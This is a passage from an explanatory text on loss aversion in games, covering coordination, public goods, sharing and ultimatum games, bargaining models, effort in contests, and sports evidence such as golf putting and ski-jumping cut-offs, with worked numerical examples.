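Loss avoidance can help players coordinate only if it rules out some of the equilibria. Poulsen and Saral (2018), in *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, studied a game in which it rules out none. Two students each choose A or B, and each gets £5 if they match and nothing if they don't. The payoffs don't favor either letter, but A stands out because it comes first in the alphabet and people associate it with top grades. This makes A a focal point, an option each player can expect the other to choose.

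In the loss version, each student started with a £10 voucher and lost £5 if they matched or the full £10 if they didn't. The final amounts were the same as in the gain version. Poulsen and Saral also compared the two versions with stakes three times as high. About 50 students took part in each of the four conditions.

| Stakes and framing | Students choosing A | Chance that a random pair matches |
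|---|---|---|
| Low, gains | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Low, losses | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| High, gains | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| High, losses | 84.6% | 73.5% |

Fewer students chose A in the loss versions than in the gain versions, although only the difference at high stakes was statistically significant. Poulsen and Saral had expected losses to make students keener to match. When asked how they had decided, more students in the loss versions said they had chosen at random, and fewer mentioned that A stood out. The data for the gain versions came from an earlier set of experiments, so the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

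Loss aversion doesn't explain this result. Both letters lead to the same two outcomes, so a student who thinks her partner is more likely to choose A has a better chance of the good outcome if she chooses A too, however much she dislikes losing. More likely, the loss framing distracted students from the focal point or made them less confident that their partners would notice it.

### Loss aversion or beliefs about others?

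A compulsory fee can turn a poor equilibrium into a loss only if players compare their outcome with what they had before paying. If they do, their own attitudes to losses might be enough to change their choices. In the stag hunt with losses, strong loss aversion (a high λ) makes Risky less attractive, so it can't explain why more students chose Risky. But the curvature of the value function makes Risky more attractive, because it makes people more willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss.

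The next table combines the two, using Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88. It shows how likely a partner must be to choose Risky before a player will choose it too.

| λ | Original stag hunt | With 60 taken off every payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 1.7 | 60% | 60% |
| 2.25 | 60% | 63% |

When the payoffs include losses, a gain-seeker with a λ of 0.5 who thinks half the students will choose Risky should switch to Risky. A student with a λ of 2.25 who thinks 61% will choose Risky should switch to Safe. A reference point of zero could therefore produce the overall rise in Risky choices, and some switching in both directions, even if students' beliefs about each other stayed the same. But tripling the payoffs doesn't change the thresholds, so a reference point of zero can't explain why losses had no overall effect at the higher stakes.

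The effect is harder to explain with expectations-based models. If players fully expect a fee, it lowers what they get and what they expected to get by the same amount, so their gains and losses don't change. When the only payoffs are in money, these models also leave the pure equilibria unchanged, so they need another rule to explain why a fee moves a group from one equilibrium to another. Kőszegi and Rabin's rule, that a player follows the best plan she can carry out, isn't enough because it takes the other players' behaviour as given. If everyone else chooses 4 in the median game, her best plan is also to choose 4, with or without a fee.

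A surprise fee doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose players are used to earning $1 a round by choosing 4, and then have to pay a $1 fee. Even the best outcome now leaves them with 30 cents, so every outcome is a loss compared with the $1 they expected. If the value function has no curvature, the loss-aversion coefficient λ then doesn't affect which choice is best.

Beliefs about others could produce the effect even if no player is loss-averse. Suppose a player in the stag hunt cares only about her average payoff. If she expects 48% of people to choose Risky when there are no losses, she will choose Safe. Once Safe means a sure loss, she will switch to Risky if she thinks at least 18% of the people who would have chosen Safe will switch too, since that brings the total to the 57% she needs. If everyone reasons like this, they will all choose Risky.

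In *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, Camerer (1997) similarly describes loss avoidance as a "focal principle" that leads players to expect equilibria in which nobody loses money. Like the letter A in Poulsen and Saral's game, it gives players a shared idea of what others will do. This seems the most natural explanation for Cachon and Camerer's results, but choices alone don't show what players believed. An experiment could test it by having subjects play the stag hunt against a computer that chooses Risky with a known probability. If subtracting 60 from every payoff still led more of them to choose Risky, beliefs about other people couldn't be the reason.

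## Do people share, cooperate and bargain differently over losses?

Players in a coordination game mostly want the same outcome, but in many games one person's gain is another's loss. Economists study such conflicts with three simple games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a project that benefits the whole group. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. The ultimatum game is the same, except that the second player (the receiver) can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing.

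On average, people share losses slightly more equally than gains, and receivers demand noticeably more over losses than over gains. Losses have no consistent effect on cooperation. Loss aversion explains less of these results than one might expect, partly because many experiments make every outcome a loss.

### How experimenters create losses

Researchers rarely make subjects pay out of their own pockets, so they hand out money first and then take some of it back. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) describes the usual design, in which both players get $10 and must share a loss of $10. If the dictator takes $4 of the loss and the receiver takes $6, they leave with $6 and $4, just as if the dictator had kept $6 of a $10 gain. In the ultimatum game, if the receiver rejects the offer, both players lose their whole $10.

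Subjects may not think of money they have just received as theirs, so some researchers pay them weeks in advance and warn them that they may have to return some of it. Others have subjects divide something unpleasant, such as waiting time or electric shocks.

Cochard and Flage found that people divided losses of money, time and physical comfort in similar proportions. Dictators who had been given their money weeks earlier left the receiver about 4 to 10 percentage points less, depending on the statistical model. These estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference, but they raise the possibility that people are more generous with money that doesn't yet feel like their own.

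### Public goods

In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1994), Andreoni changed only the wording of a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, students in groups of five divided 60 tokens between themselves and the group. Each token paid one cent to a student who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if it was contributed. Each student would earn $1.50 a round if everyone contributed everything and 60 cents if everyone kept everything, but a student always earned more by keeping their own tokens.

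Half of the 80 students read instructions that described contributions as helping the others. The other half read that keeping a token would cost each of the others half a cent, and that everyone would automatically get $1.20 per round. A player would earn the same $1.20 from the other four players' contributions if they gave everything, so the final payoffs were the same in both versions.

Students contributed 33.6% of their tokens with the positive wording and 16.2% with the negative wording. By the last round, they contributed 20.9% and 1.0%.

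A player's aversion to losing her own money can't explain this. Keeping a token rather than contributing it earns her an extra half cent in either version, so if she cares only about her own money and has a fixed reference point, she should keep everything whatever her λ. Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing good more than they dislike doing harm. The wording may also have changed what students expected of each other, since many people contribute only if they think others will. Bernold (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, found that both preferences and beliefs predicted cooperation, and that a game's label affected how strongly each did so.

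Confusion is less likely to explain the difference, because all but one of the students correctly answered two questions about how to maximize their earnings. It may still explain some of the contributions in both versions. In a separate study, *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni attributed only about half of all cooperation to people who understood that they would earn more by not contributing.

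Park repeated the wording comparison in 2000 and got a similar result, but the wider evidence is mixed. *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2017) reviews experiments that compare giving to a common pool with taking from one. In several, subjects cooperated more when giving, but in several others, including a large one by Fosgaard and colleagues, they cooperated more when taking.

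Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues (2008), in *Framing Effects in Public Goods*, changed the payoffs as well as the wording. They put 144 students at the University of Alicante into groups of three, and each student chose whether to contribute. In the gain version, everyone won 50 pesetas (about €0.30) if enough members contributed, and each contributor paid a cost. In the loss version, everyone lost 50 pesetas unless enough members contributed, and anyone who didn't contribute gained the amount that contributing would have cost. Costs varied randomly between 0 and 55 pesetas.

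A student with a cost of 20 therefore ended up with 30 pesetas less in the loss version, whatever anyone did. The students responded to this small fixed difference, which a standard player would have ignored.

| Contributors needed | Contribution rate, gain version | Contribution rate, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 of 3 | 39% | 46% |
| 3 of 3 | 31% | 58% |

Loss aversion can explain the bottom row. Suppose a student has a cost of 20, a λ of 2 and no curvature, and thinks there is a probability q that both of the others will contribute. In the gain version, if she contributes, she gains 30 if they do too and loses 20 if they don't, which feels to her like losing 40. She should contribute only if q is at least 57%. In the loss version, she loses either nothing or 50 if she contributes, and 30 for certain if she doesn't. None of these outcomes is a gain, so λ cancels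 and q needs to be only 40%. A player with no loss aversion has that same threshold in both versions. The loss version therefore encourages loss-averse players to contribute by removing the extra weight they put on the risk of paying for nothing.

The same reasoning gives the wrong prediction when one contributor is enough. The student would then contribute if she thought the chance of someone else contributing was below 60% in the gain version, or below 75% in the loss version. Losses should therefore have raised contributions, but they lowered them. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues point out that prospect theory can produce this result if λ is low and people misweight probabilities.

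When the project needed all three members, students were also more likely to expect both of the others to contribute in the loss version (55% of guesses) than in the gain version (29%). Some students may have contributed mainly because they expected losses to motivate the others. Bolle and Spiller found no framing effect in a similar game with four different thresholds, so the result may also depend on details of the design.

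### Cooperation when every outcome is a loss

Ispano and Schwardmann used the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two players each claim between €3 and €8. Both get the lower claim, but the player who made it gets €3 extra and the other pays a €3 penalty. If one player claims €8 and the other claims €7.90, the first gets €4.90 and the second gets €10.90. Each player wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim €3.

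In the loss version, subjects got €11 in cash at the start and then claimed losses of between €3 and €8. The final payments were the same as in the gain version. By the fifth round, the average claim was equivalent to €4.96 in the loss version, compared with €3.51 in the gain version. In a second experiment with ten rounds, claims again started higher in the loss version, but the difference had disappeared by the last two rounds.

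Every possible outcome was a loss in one version of the game and a gain in the other, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ doesn't affect the choice. Ispano and Schwardmann suggest two other reasons why claims were higher over losses. First, a high claim is risky, and subjects took more risks in separate gambles over losses, as the curvature of the value function predicts. Second, subjects made more mistakes over losses. In a quiz about the game, they averaged 4.2 correct answers out of 8 when the questions concerned losses and wrong answers cost them money, and 5.9 when the questions concerned gains and right answers earned them money. Subjects with lower quiz scores made higher claims.

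Generosity doesn't seem to have been the reason. In a dictator game over €8, the same subjects left their partners an average of €3.21 over losses and €3.14 over gains. Mistakes are also consistent with the results of a version with a bonus and penalty of only €0.50, where high claims were sensible and subjects claimed slightly less over losses.

The evidence on risk is less consistent. Ispano and Schwardmann cite an experiment in which people playing Chicken, where cooperating is the safe choice, cooperated less over losses. But Sorensen (2018), in *Creating a Domain of Losses in the Laboratory*, found the opposite at first in a game modelled on vaccination. Players in groups of six chose between a safe option that left them with 18 units and another that left them with between about 13 and 23, depending on how many players chose it. The more who did, the less each of them got. Some players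 started with 25 units, so they could only lose, and others with 7, so they could only gain. In the first five rounds, 42% of players facing losses chose the safe, cooperative option, compared with 33% of those facing gains. In the last five rounds, about 42% chose it in both cases.

If losses simply made people take more risks, they should have chosen the safe option less often. The effect of losses faded with practice in both experiments, which is the clearer similarity between them.

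In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about her own payoff should defect whatever her attitude to risk, and experiments have found no clear overall difference in cooperation between gains and losses. However, De Dreu and McCusker (1997) reported that people with a cooperative outlook cooperated more over losses. In *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025) write that it is still unclear exactly how people's social decisions depend on whether outcomes are above or below zero.

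### Sharing a loss

Buchan, Croson and colleagues (2005), in *Gain and Loss Ultimatums*, had the same people play ultimatum games over gains and losses. In the United States, China and Japan, both offers and demands were higher over losses than over gains. Zhou and Wu (2011), in *Sharing losses and sharing gains*, ran three experiments in which receivers generally rejected unfair offers more often over losses. Subjects also rated the same unequal division as less fair when it involved losses.

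Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of loss-sharing in a meta-analysis. Dictators left receivers an average of 39% of the money at stake, compared with 28% in an earlier meta-analysis of ordinary dictator games. Different people took part in the two sets of studies, so Cochard and Flage also looked at experiments that had tested both versions, where the differences were smaller.

| Player | Change over losses, in standard deviations |
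|---|---|
| Dictators | 0.18 more left to the receiver |
| Proposers in ultimatum games | 0.13 more offered (p = 0.06) |
| Receivers in ultimatum games | 0.39 more demanded |

The result for receivers is the most reliable, as it varied no more between studies than chance would produce, while the results for dictators and proposers varied more. Of the 38 comparisons that Cochard and Flage list, 21 found more equal offers or higher demands over losses, 14 found no significant difference and 3 found the reverse. Antinyan, Corazzini and colleagues (2022) argue from dictator games, in *Mind the framing when studying social preferences in the domain of losses*, that the way experimenters present the loss can also matter. Students' choices in these games may not reflect other people's, since non-students left the other player about 12 percentage points more when sharing losses.

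### Why do receivers demand more?

Loss aversion should make receivers less demanding, because rejecting an offer means losing everything. Cochard and Flage compare this effect with that of disliking inequality. Suppose a receiver dislikes being a dollar behind the proposer as much as she likes having a dollar of her own. If the proposer offers her x out of a $10 gain, she is behind by 10 − 2x. She accepts if x is at least 10 − 2x, so the offer must be at least $3.33.

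Now suppose the players share a $10 loss and she weighs her own money twice as heavily, but inequality no more than before. She accepts being left with x dollars if 2x is at least 10 − 2x, so her minimum is $2.50. She demands more than $3.33 only if losses increase her dislike of inequality by a larger factor than her concern for her own money. For example, if her dislike of inequality triples while the weight on her own money doubles, she demands $3.75.

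Cochard and Flage conclude that this is what happens. Zhou and Wu's fairness ratings support that conclusion, but the curvature of the value function is another possible explanation. A responder who accepts $2 of a $10 gain gets $2 instead of nothing. If she accepts the same division of a $10 loss, she loses $8 instead of $10. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the first difference has a value of 1.84 and the second a value of 1.35 times λ. If λ is below about 1.36, as estimates for small stakes often are, she gives up less value by rejecting the offer over losses, so she may reject it more readily even if she cares no more about fairness.

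Dictators may be more generous over losses because they feel more responsible for a partner who is losing money. Confusion could also contribute, if people who find losses hard to think about fall back on an equal split. Curvature doesn't explain the generosity, because giving up another dollar would usually hurt dictators slightly more over losses than over gains.

A stronger reluctance to harm others would explain the dictators' behaviour but not Andreoni's results, in which people contributed less when the instructions described keeping tokens as harmful. Unlike Andreoni's students, a dictator doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. If the negative wording made the students expect smaller contributions from each other, the two results would be compatible.

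### When a concession feels like a loss

In most real negotiations, both sides make offers and give things up. Suppose two business partners can each give up something worth 10 to them in return for something worth 15, for a net gain of 5 each. If each has a λ of 2 and treats the concession as a separate loss, giving it up feels like losing 20, so both refuse. They would accept if they considered only the net gain.

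*Loss Aversion and Bargaining* (Shalev, 1997) cites 1980s experiments by Max Bazerman, Margaret Neale and others in which negotiators were more likely to agree when the experimenters described outcomes as gains rather than losses. It also cites work by De Dreu and colleagues as evidence that people try harder to minimize losses than to maximize gains. Fear of conceding may explain the failed agreements, but so may curvature, which makes people more willing to risk a breakdown to avoid a certain loss. Miettinen (2019) treats being behind the other side in a deadlocked negotiation as a loss and uses curvature to explain when people escalate a conflict.

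Negotiators may also try to change each other's reference points. Kahneman suggested in 1992 that some of their messages serve this purpose. Shalev built this into a model in which two players divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The model starts from Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over disagreement. It then requires each player's reference point to equal the share she gets.

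Suppose she has a λ of 2 and he has a λ of 1. Any share for her between a third and a half then satisfies this requirement, because her expectations help to determine how hard she bargains. Shalev narrows the range by assuming that each player can influence what the other expects. He gains by lowering her expectations, while she gains nothing by changing his, because he isn't loss-averse. She ends up with a third. In general, her share is

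his λ ÷ (her λ + his λ).

Two equally loss-averse players split the pie in half. Against a player with no loss aversion, someone with a λ of 1.7 gets 37%.

Shalev gets the same formula from a model in which the players take turns making offers and the pie shrinks after each rejection. Suppose it shrinks by 1% each time and players feel the shrinkage as a loss. By waiting, he loses 1% of the value of his share and she loses 2% of the value of hers. If she makes the first offer, she can get only 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or about 33.6% of the pie. Her share approaches a third as the shrinkage gets smaller.

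In Shalev's model, a loss-averse negotiator gives way because she expects an agreement, so a delay or breakdown would feel like a loss. The business partners refuse to give way because they measure losses from what they already have. Predicting whether a loss-averse negotiator will be tough or accommodating therefore requires knowing which loss she is trying to avoid.

Shalev thought the highest offer a player had turned down would be a more natural reference point, but didn't use it because it made the game too hard to solve. Driesen, Perea ý Monsuwé and Peters later found an equilibrium for that case in *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion*.

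In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues tested two other possible reference points in the laboratory. Their model predicts that if players measure gains and losses from what they would get by walking away, that amount affects the agreement only if it is better than what they would otherwise have got. If players measure from what they contributed to the pie, those who contributed more should get larger shares. The first prediction was correct. Contributions affected the division when the experiment made them a reference point, but not quite as the model predicted.

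## Does loss aversion raise or lower effort in contests?

In a contest, players spend effort or money to improve their chances of winning a prize, and the losers get nothing back. Promotions, sports matches and lobbying all work this way. A loss-averse player might try harder because she hates losing, or hold back because trying harder would raise her hopes and make losing hurt more. In theory, either can happen, depending on her reference point and her chance of winning.

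### When a rival works hard

Suppose two players compete for a prize v, and one of them has a chance P of winning. Her reference point is the amount she expects to win on average, vP, and it adjusts to both players' efforts. If she wins, she gets v(1 − P) more than she expected, and if she loses, she gets vP less. Multiplying each by its probability gives vP(1 − P) in both cases, but the loss counts for more. With δ as the net loss weight, her expected utility is

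vP − δvP(1 − P) − cost of effort.

Gill and Prowse (2012), in *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, tested this model with a contest in which

P = (50 + her score − her rival's score) ÷ 100.

One more point always raises her chance of winning by one percentage point, whatever her rival's score. Without loss aversion, that point is worth v/100 to her. With loss aversion, it is worth

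(v/100) × [1 − δ(1 − 2P)].

The difference comes from P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. If she is behind, another point brings the contest closer to even and exposes her to more disappointment, whereas if she is ahead, it makes the result more certain. The next table shows what one more point is worth to a player who has scored 25 and is competing for £2.

| Rival's score | Her chance of winning | Value of a point, δ = 0 | Value of a point, δ = 1 |
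|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 2.0p | 2.4p |
| 25 | 50% | 2.0p | 2.0p |
| 35 | 40% | 2.0p | 1.6p |

A loss-averse player should therefore do less when she sees that her rival has worked hard. If δ is 0, her rival's score shouldn't affect her effort.

A fixed reference point doesn't produce this discouragement. If she counts from the money she already has, winning the £2 prize feels like gaining £2. If she counts from having won the prize and has λ = 2, missing it feels like losing £4. One more point is worth 2p in the first case and 4p in the second, so her reference point affects how hard she works, but her rival's score still doesn't. The same is true if she dislikes risk, enjoys winning for its own sake or dislikes earning less than her rival. These change how much better winning is than losing, but not how much one more point improves her chances.

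### The slider experiment

Gill and Prowse ran the contest with 120 students in Oxford in 2009. Each student had two minutes to drag as many of 48 on-screen sliders as possible to exactly the halfway mark, and scored a point for each one placed correctly. Half the students went first, and the others saw their rival's score before they started. Each pair competed for a random prize between 10p and £3.90, and the students changed rivals after each of the ten paid rounds.

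Students who went second did less when their rival had scored highly, but only when the prize was large. The effect was statistically significant for prizes of £2 or more. At a prize of £3.90, a 40-point increase in the rival's score reduced the student's own score by about 6 points, from an average of 25. Few rivals' scores differed by that much, and a more typical difference of 10 points would have reduced the student's score by about 1.5.

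Gill and Prowse then estimated the average δ and its variation between people by finding the values that made simulated players behave most like the real ones. Their preferred estimate of the average was 1.73. Each extra point by the rival reduced a typical player's own score by 0.030 points when the prize was £2, and a strongly loss-averse player's by 0.127 points when the prize was £3.90. With a more flexible model of the cost of effort, the average δ was 1.76 and the two reductions were 0.028 and 0.107 points. The estimates also implied that 17% of people had a negative δ, which means they were gain-seeking.

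An average δ of 1.73 corresponds to an observed ratio of losses to gains between 1.9 and 2.7 if η is between 0 and 1. A δ above 1 has odd implications when the chance of winning is low, even though that ratio looks ordinary. A player with a δ of 1.73 would rather have no prize at stake whenever her chance of winning is below 42%. Below 21%, another point would make her worse off even if it took no effort, because it would raise her hopes too much. By Gill and Prowse's estimates, a fifth of people have a δ above 3.3. Those people would rather have no prize at stake unless their chance of winning was at least 70%, which is hard to believe. The experiment offers little direct evidence about such cases, because most pairs had similar scores and so their chances of winning were fairly even.

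Gill and Prowse considered several other explanations for the discouragement. Students who copied their rivals or returned a favour would have worked harder against a hard-working rival, but they worked less hard. Confusion is also unlikely, since 90% of a separate group of students answered all ten questions about the rules correctly. Ordinary probability weighting, which exaggerates small chances, would have encouraged players who were far behind, and the data showed no sign of this. But Masatlioglu and Raymond showed that a player who is pessimistic about every chance would behave just like a loss-averse one as long as δ is no more than 1.

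Gill and Prowse also concluded that expectations adjust almost instantly. Discouragement alone doesn't show this, because a player would still be discouraged if her reference point reflected her rival's score but not her own effort. When they allowed for this possibility, they estimated that 94% to 99% of the reference point moved with the player's own effort, though with a wide margin of error. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Heffetz's suggestion that subjects need time to get used to the odds.

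### A larger replication

Gächter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 540 students in Nottingham, mainly to test whether it matters that the rival is a person. If a player dislikes being behind someone else more than she dislikes being ahead, winning is worth more to her against a person. With the earlier values of 0.5 for each pound behind and 0.25 for each pound ahead, winning a £2 prize instead of losing it would be worth £2.50, so a rival's hard work should discourage her more.

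Two-thirds of the students played the original game. The others played alone against a "given number", which was really the score of a student in the original game. Gächter and colleagues ran both versions in three waves. In the first, smaller screens made the sliders shorter and the task harder, a problem the researchers corrected for the other two. In the third, they also used the same prizes as Gill and Prowse and recruited students with little experience of experiments.

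The two versions gave similar results, but neither showed reliable discouragement. These are the estimates of the average δ:

| Wave | Against a person | Against a number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 2 | −0.59 | −1.93 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.63 |

When Gächter and colleagues applied the same method to Gill and Prowse's data, they estimated loss aversion at 1.77. Of their own six estimates, only one, −1.93, differed significantly from zero, and it would mean players were strongly gain-seeking. They were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from it because the estimates varied widely between waves and the model often fitted poorly.

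They also point out that their students barely responded to the prizes. Students who went first scored 0.67 points more for each extra pound in the original experiment, but only 0.23 to 0.28 points more in the replication. Students who went second, or played against a number, hardly responded to the prize. In the model, a rival's score matters to a player only because it changes how much of the prize's value she gains from another point, so a player who doesn't care about the prize has no reason to care about her rival's score.

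The replication is therefore weaker evidence against loss aversion than its size suggests. But it had six times as many second players as the original, and they worked about as hard as Gill and Prowse's students. This suggests that something other than money motivated them, since another slider was worth at most about 4p before any effect of loss aversion, and the alternative was to sit still for two minutes. A task like this may be a poor way to measure δ, which also makes the original estimate less reliable.

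### When both players choose at once

If both players choose their effort at the same time, each has to anticipate what the other will do. Gill and Stone (2010), in *Fairness and Desert in Tournaments*, study contests in which players measure gains and losses from what they feel they deserve, which depends on how hard they worked compared with their rival. In a fair contest, what a player feels she deserves equals what she can expect to win on average, so the formula is the same as before.

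Suppose two identical players compete for a prize of 100 under the rule from the slider experiment, and an effort of e costs 0.025e². Without loss aversion, each chooses an effort of 20. Mild loss aversion doesn't change that choice, because each player has a 50% chance of winning, and at those odds a little more effort barely changes the risk of disappointment.

With these numbers, the equal outcome becomes unstable once δ exceeds 1.25. If one player works slightly harder, the other cuts back by more than the increase, which encourages the first to work harder still. When δ is 1.3, they end up in an equilibrium where one chooses an effort of 41.7 and the other makes no effort. The first then has a 92% chance of winning, so neither is likely to be surprised by the result. Two identical players can therefore behave very differently, although the theory doesn't determine which of them will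 give up.

A head start has a similar effect even when loss aversion is mild. Suppose one player begins 10 points ahead and both players feel she deserves the lead. Without loss aversion, both still choose an effort of 20. With a δ of 0.5, the favourite chooses 23.3 and the underdog 16.7, which raises the favourite's chance of winning from 60% to 67%.

Gill and Stone cite laboratory results that fit these predictions. In 1992, Schotter and Weigelt found that players with an advantage tended to work harder than their rivals. Earlier experiments with identical players had found more variation in effort than the standard theory predicts. One player in each pair may have worked hard while the other gave up, but mistakes or differences in ability could also explain the variation. Most of the published results can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because they give average effort across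 pairs and not the difference within each pair.

Many other contests are lottery contests, also called Tullock contests, in which a player's chance of winning is her share of everyone's spending, as in a raffle. *Expectations-based loss aversion in contests* (Fu, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that when players differ, loss aversion reduces total effort, leads some weaker players to drop out, and makes stronger players more likely to win. The working-paper version, *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion in Contests* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusions using preferred personal equilibrium, so the results don't depend on expectations adjusting to each player's choice.

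For example, suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, and each unit the favourite spends counts twice.

| δ | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Total | Favourite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 40.0 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 30.0 | 82% |

Mild loss aversion makes the favourite spend more to avoid an unexpected defeat. As loss aversion (δ) increases, the underdog spends so little that the favourite can spend less too. With more than two players, loss aversion reduces spending even when the players are identical, because none of them is a favourite. Four identical players would each spend 18.8 without loss aversion and 15.9 with a δ of 0.3.

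Fallucchi and Trevisan (2024), in *Tullock contest with reference‐dependent preferences*, also find that loss aversion makes the favourite spend more and the underdog less. They note that Fu and colleagues' results cover only values of δ up to 1/3. Gill and Prowse's average estimate of δ is about five times that limit, so if it is right, the theory does not cover most people.

### Does loss aversion explain overspending?

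In laboratory contests, players often spend more than the standard equilibrium predicts. Expectations-based loss aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, since it reduces total spending or leaves it unchanged in the lottery contests above. Overspending is even harder to explain if the reference point is fixed at the money a player had before the contest, because her spending can then count as a loss. In the expectations-based model, her spending isn't a loss because she knows what she will spend.

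The next table shows what each of two identical players spends in a lottery contest for a prize of 100. Without loss aversion, each spends 25.

| How players count gains and losses | λ = 2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From what they expected (δ no more than 1) | 25 | 25 |
| From their initial money, netting spending against the prize | 20 | 28.6 |
| From their initial money, counting spending and the prize separately | 12.5 | 50 |

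In the second row, only the loser feels her spending as a loss, while in the third the winner does too. Novemsky and Kahneman's poker comparison suggests that people may feel money as a loss when they could get nothing for it, which makes a fixed reference point plausible here. But with that reference point, loss-averse players would spend too little, and only gain-seekers would spend too much.

Fallucchi and Trevisan accept that their model can't fully explain how much people spend in experiments. Its advantage is that it allows for differences between players, including gain-seekers, who react in the opposite way from loss-averse players. But gain-seekers would have to be numerous or extreme to raise average spending much above the standard prediction.

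Overconfidence is another possible cause of overspending. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model players who overestimate how much their effort improves their chances. In their model, moderate overconfidence increases effort and can lead to overspending, while extreme overconfidence reduces effort. The threshold between the two depends on the number of players. Overconfidence also draws more people into the contest, unlike loss aversion, which leads some to drop out.

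Rivalry may also raise investment. Gächter and colleagues describe an experiment by Herrmann and Orzen in which people invested more against another person than against a number chosen by a computer. Eisenkopf and Teyssier also found higher average investment when people had rivals. These results suggest that some people pay for the satisfaction of beating someone. Gächter and colleagues found no such effect in the slider task, but their subjects spent effort rather than money.

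Players may also spend more to keep something they already have. In *Property rights and loss aversion in contests*, Chowdhury and Jeon compare three versions of the same contest. In the first, nobody starts with a prize. In the second, both players start with one and the loser has to give theirs up. In the third, one player starts with a prize that the other can take. If players measure gains and losses from what they start with, treat spending as a separate loss and have a λ of 2, each spends 12.5 in the first version and 25 in the second, where λ cancels because both the prize and the spending are losses. In the third, the owner spends 22.2 and the challenger 11.1. These differences don't produce overspending either, but they would show that players' reference points depend on who owns the prize.

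### Do people try harder when they are behind?

Sports offer larger stakes and more experienced players. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025) review the main findings in *Varying reference-point salience*. In 2011, Pope and Schweitzer reported that professional golfers putt better for par, the usual number of shots for a hole, than for birdie, one shot fewer, even though each putt saves one shot and only the total matters. This fits a fixed reference point at par, where missing a par putt means a loss and missing a birdie putt only forgoes a gain.

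Berger and Pope (2011) found that basketball teams that were narrowly behind at half-time were more likely to win. They argued that these teams tried harder because they were facing a loss. But Teeselink and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in a range of other settings and couldn't replicate it.

Even in theory, loss aversion gives a team that is slightly behind only a little more reason to try than its opponent. Suppose a team trails by one point at half-time, and the second half will change the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the team has about a 46% chance of winning. If both teams care about the final margin, treat a tie as the reference point and have a λ of 2, another point is worth 2 to a team that ends up behind and 1 to a team that ends up ahead. On average, another point is worth 1.54 to the trailing team and 1.46 to the leading team,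 a difference of about 5%.

Now suppose the teams care only about winning and measure gains and losses against what they expect. With a δ of 1, a small increase in the chance of winning is worth 0.92 to the trailing team and 1.08 to the leading team, compared with 1 for a team that isn't loss-averse. The leading team now has a reason to try about 17% harder than the trailing team. Krumer and colleagues compare its lead to a mug its owner doesn't want to give up.

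The two arguments conflict because they use different reference points. If the reference point is a tie, the trailing team is more likely to end up with a loss, but if it is the expected result, the leading team has more to lose. If both teams used winning as their reference point, defeat would hurt them equally and loss aversion wouldn't give either a stronger reason to try. A finding that trailing teams do better or worse therefore can't test loss aversion unless we know the teams' reference points.

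Krumer and colleagues tried to settle this with data from men's World Cup ski jumping. Fifty jumpers compete in the first round of each event, and only the best 30 advance to the second round and win prize money. Their ranks in an earlier qualifying round don't count toward their first-round scores. But a jumper who qualified 30th might expect to reach the second round, while one who qualified 31st might not.

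A change in the rules made this cut-off easier to notice. Through the 2016–17 season, the top ten jumpers in the World Cup standings didn't have to qualify, so the jumper who was effectively 30th was listed as 20th in the qualifying results. From the next season, everyone had to qualify, so the jumper in 30th place was listed as 30th. Krumer and colleagues compared jumpers just above and below the cut-off, using 4,790 first-round jumps from three seasons before the change and three after.

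| Qualifying ranks compared | Extra chance of advancing above the cut-off, before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with 31 | 7.5 points (not significant) | 29.5 points |
| 29–30 with 31–32 | 6.1 points (not significant) | 26.6 points |

Jumpers just above the cut-off also jumped further after the change, so biased style judges can't be the whole explanation. Krumer and colleagues conclude that loss aversion made these jumpers perform better, but only when the reference point was easy to notice.

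The evidence that the rule change mattered is weaker than it looks in the table. The comparison between ranks 30 and 31 after the rule change uses only 89 jumps. Krumer and colleagues tested directly whether the effect had grown and estimated an increase of 18 to 22 percentage points, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. The increase is smaller in wider groups. Before the rule change, jumpers ranked 26 to 30 were 13 percentage points more likely to advance than those ranked 31 to 35, and after it they were 19 points more likely.

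The difference may also be due to confidence rather than loss aversion. A jumper who sees that she is in the top 30 may become more confident, and confidence could matter more than effort in a sport that depends on a few seconds of precise movement.

The result is also hard to explain if jumpers have correct expectations. Jumpers ranked 30th and 31st have almost the same ability, so they should expect almost the same chance of advancing, unless the cut-off affects them in some other way. For loss aversion to make them perform differently, jumpers would have to treat being ranked 30th as a sign that they belong in the second round. That belief could become self-fulfilling if it made them jump better, but it would initially be based on their rank rather than their real chances.

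## How does loss aversion change bids in auctions?

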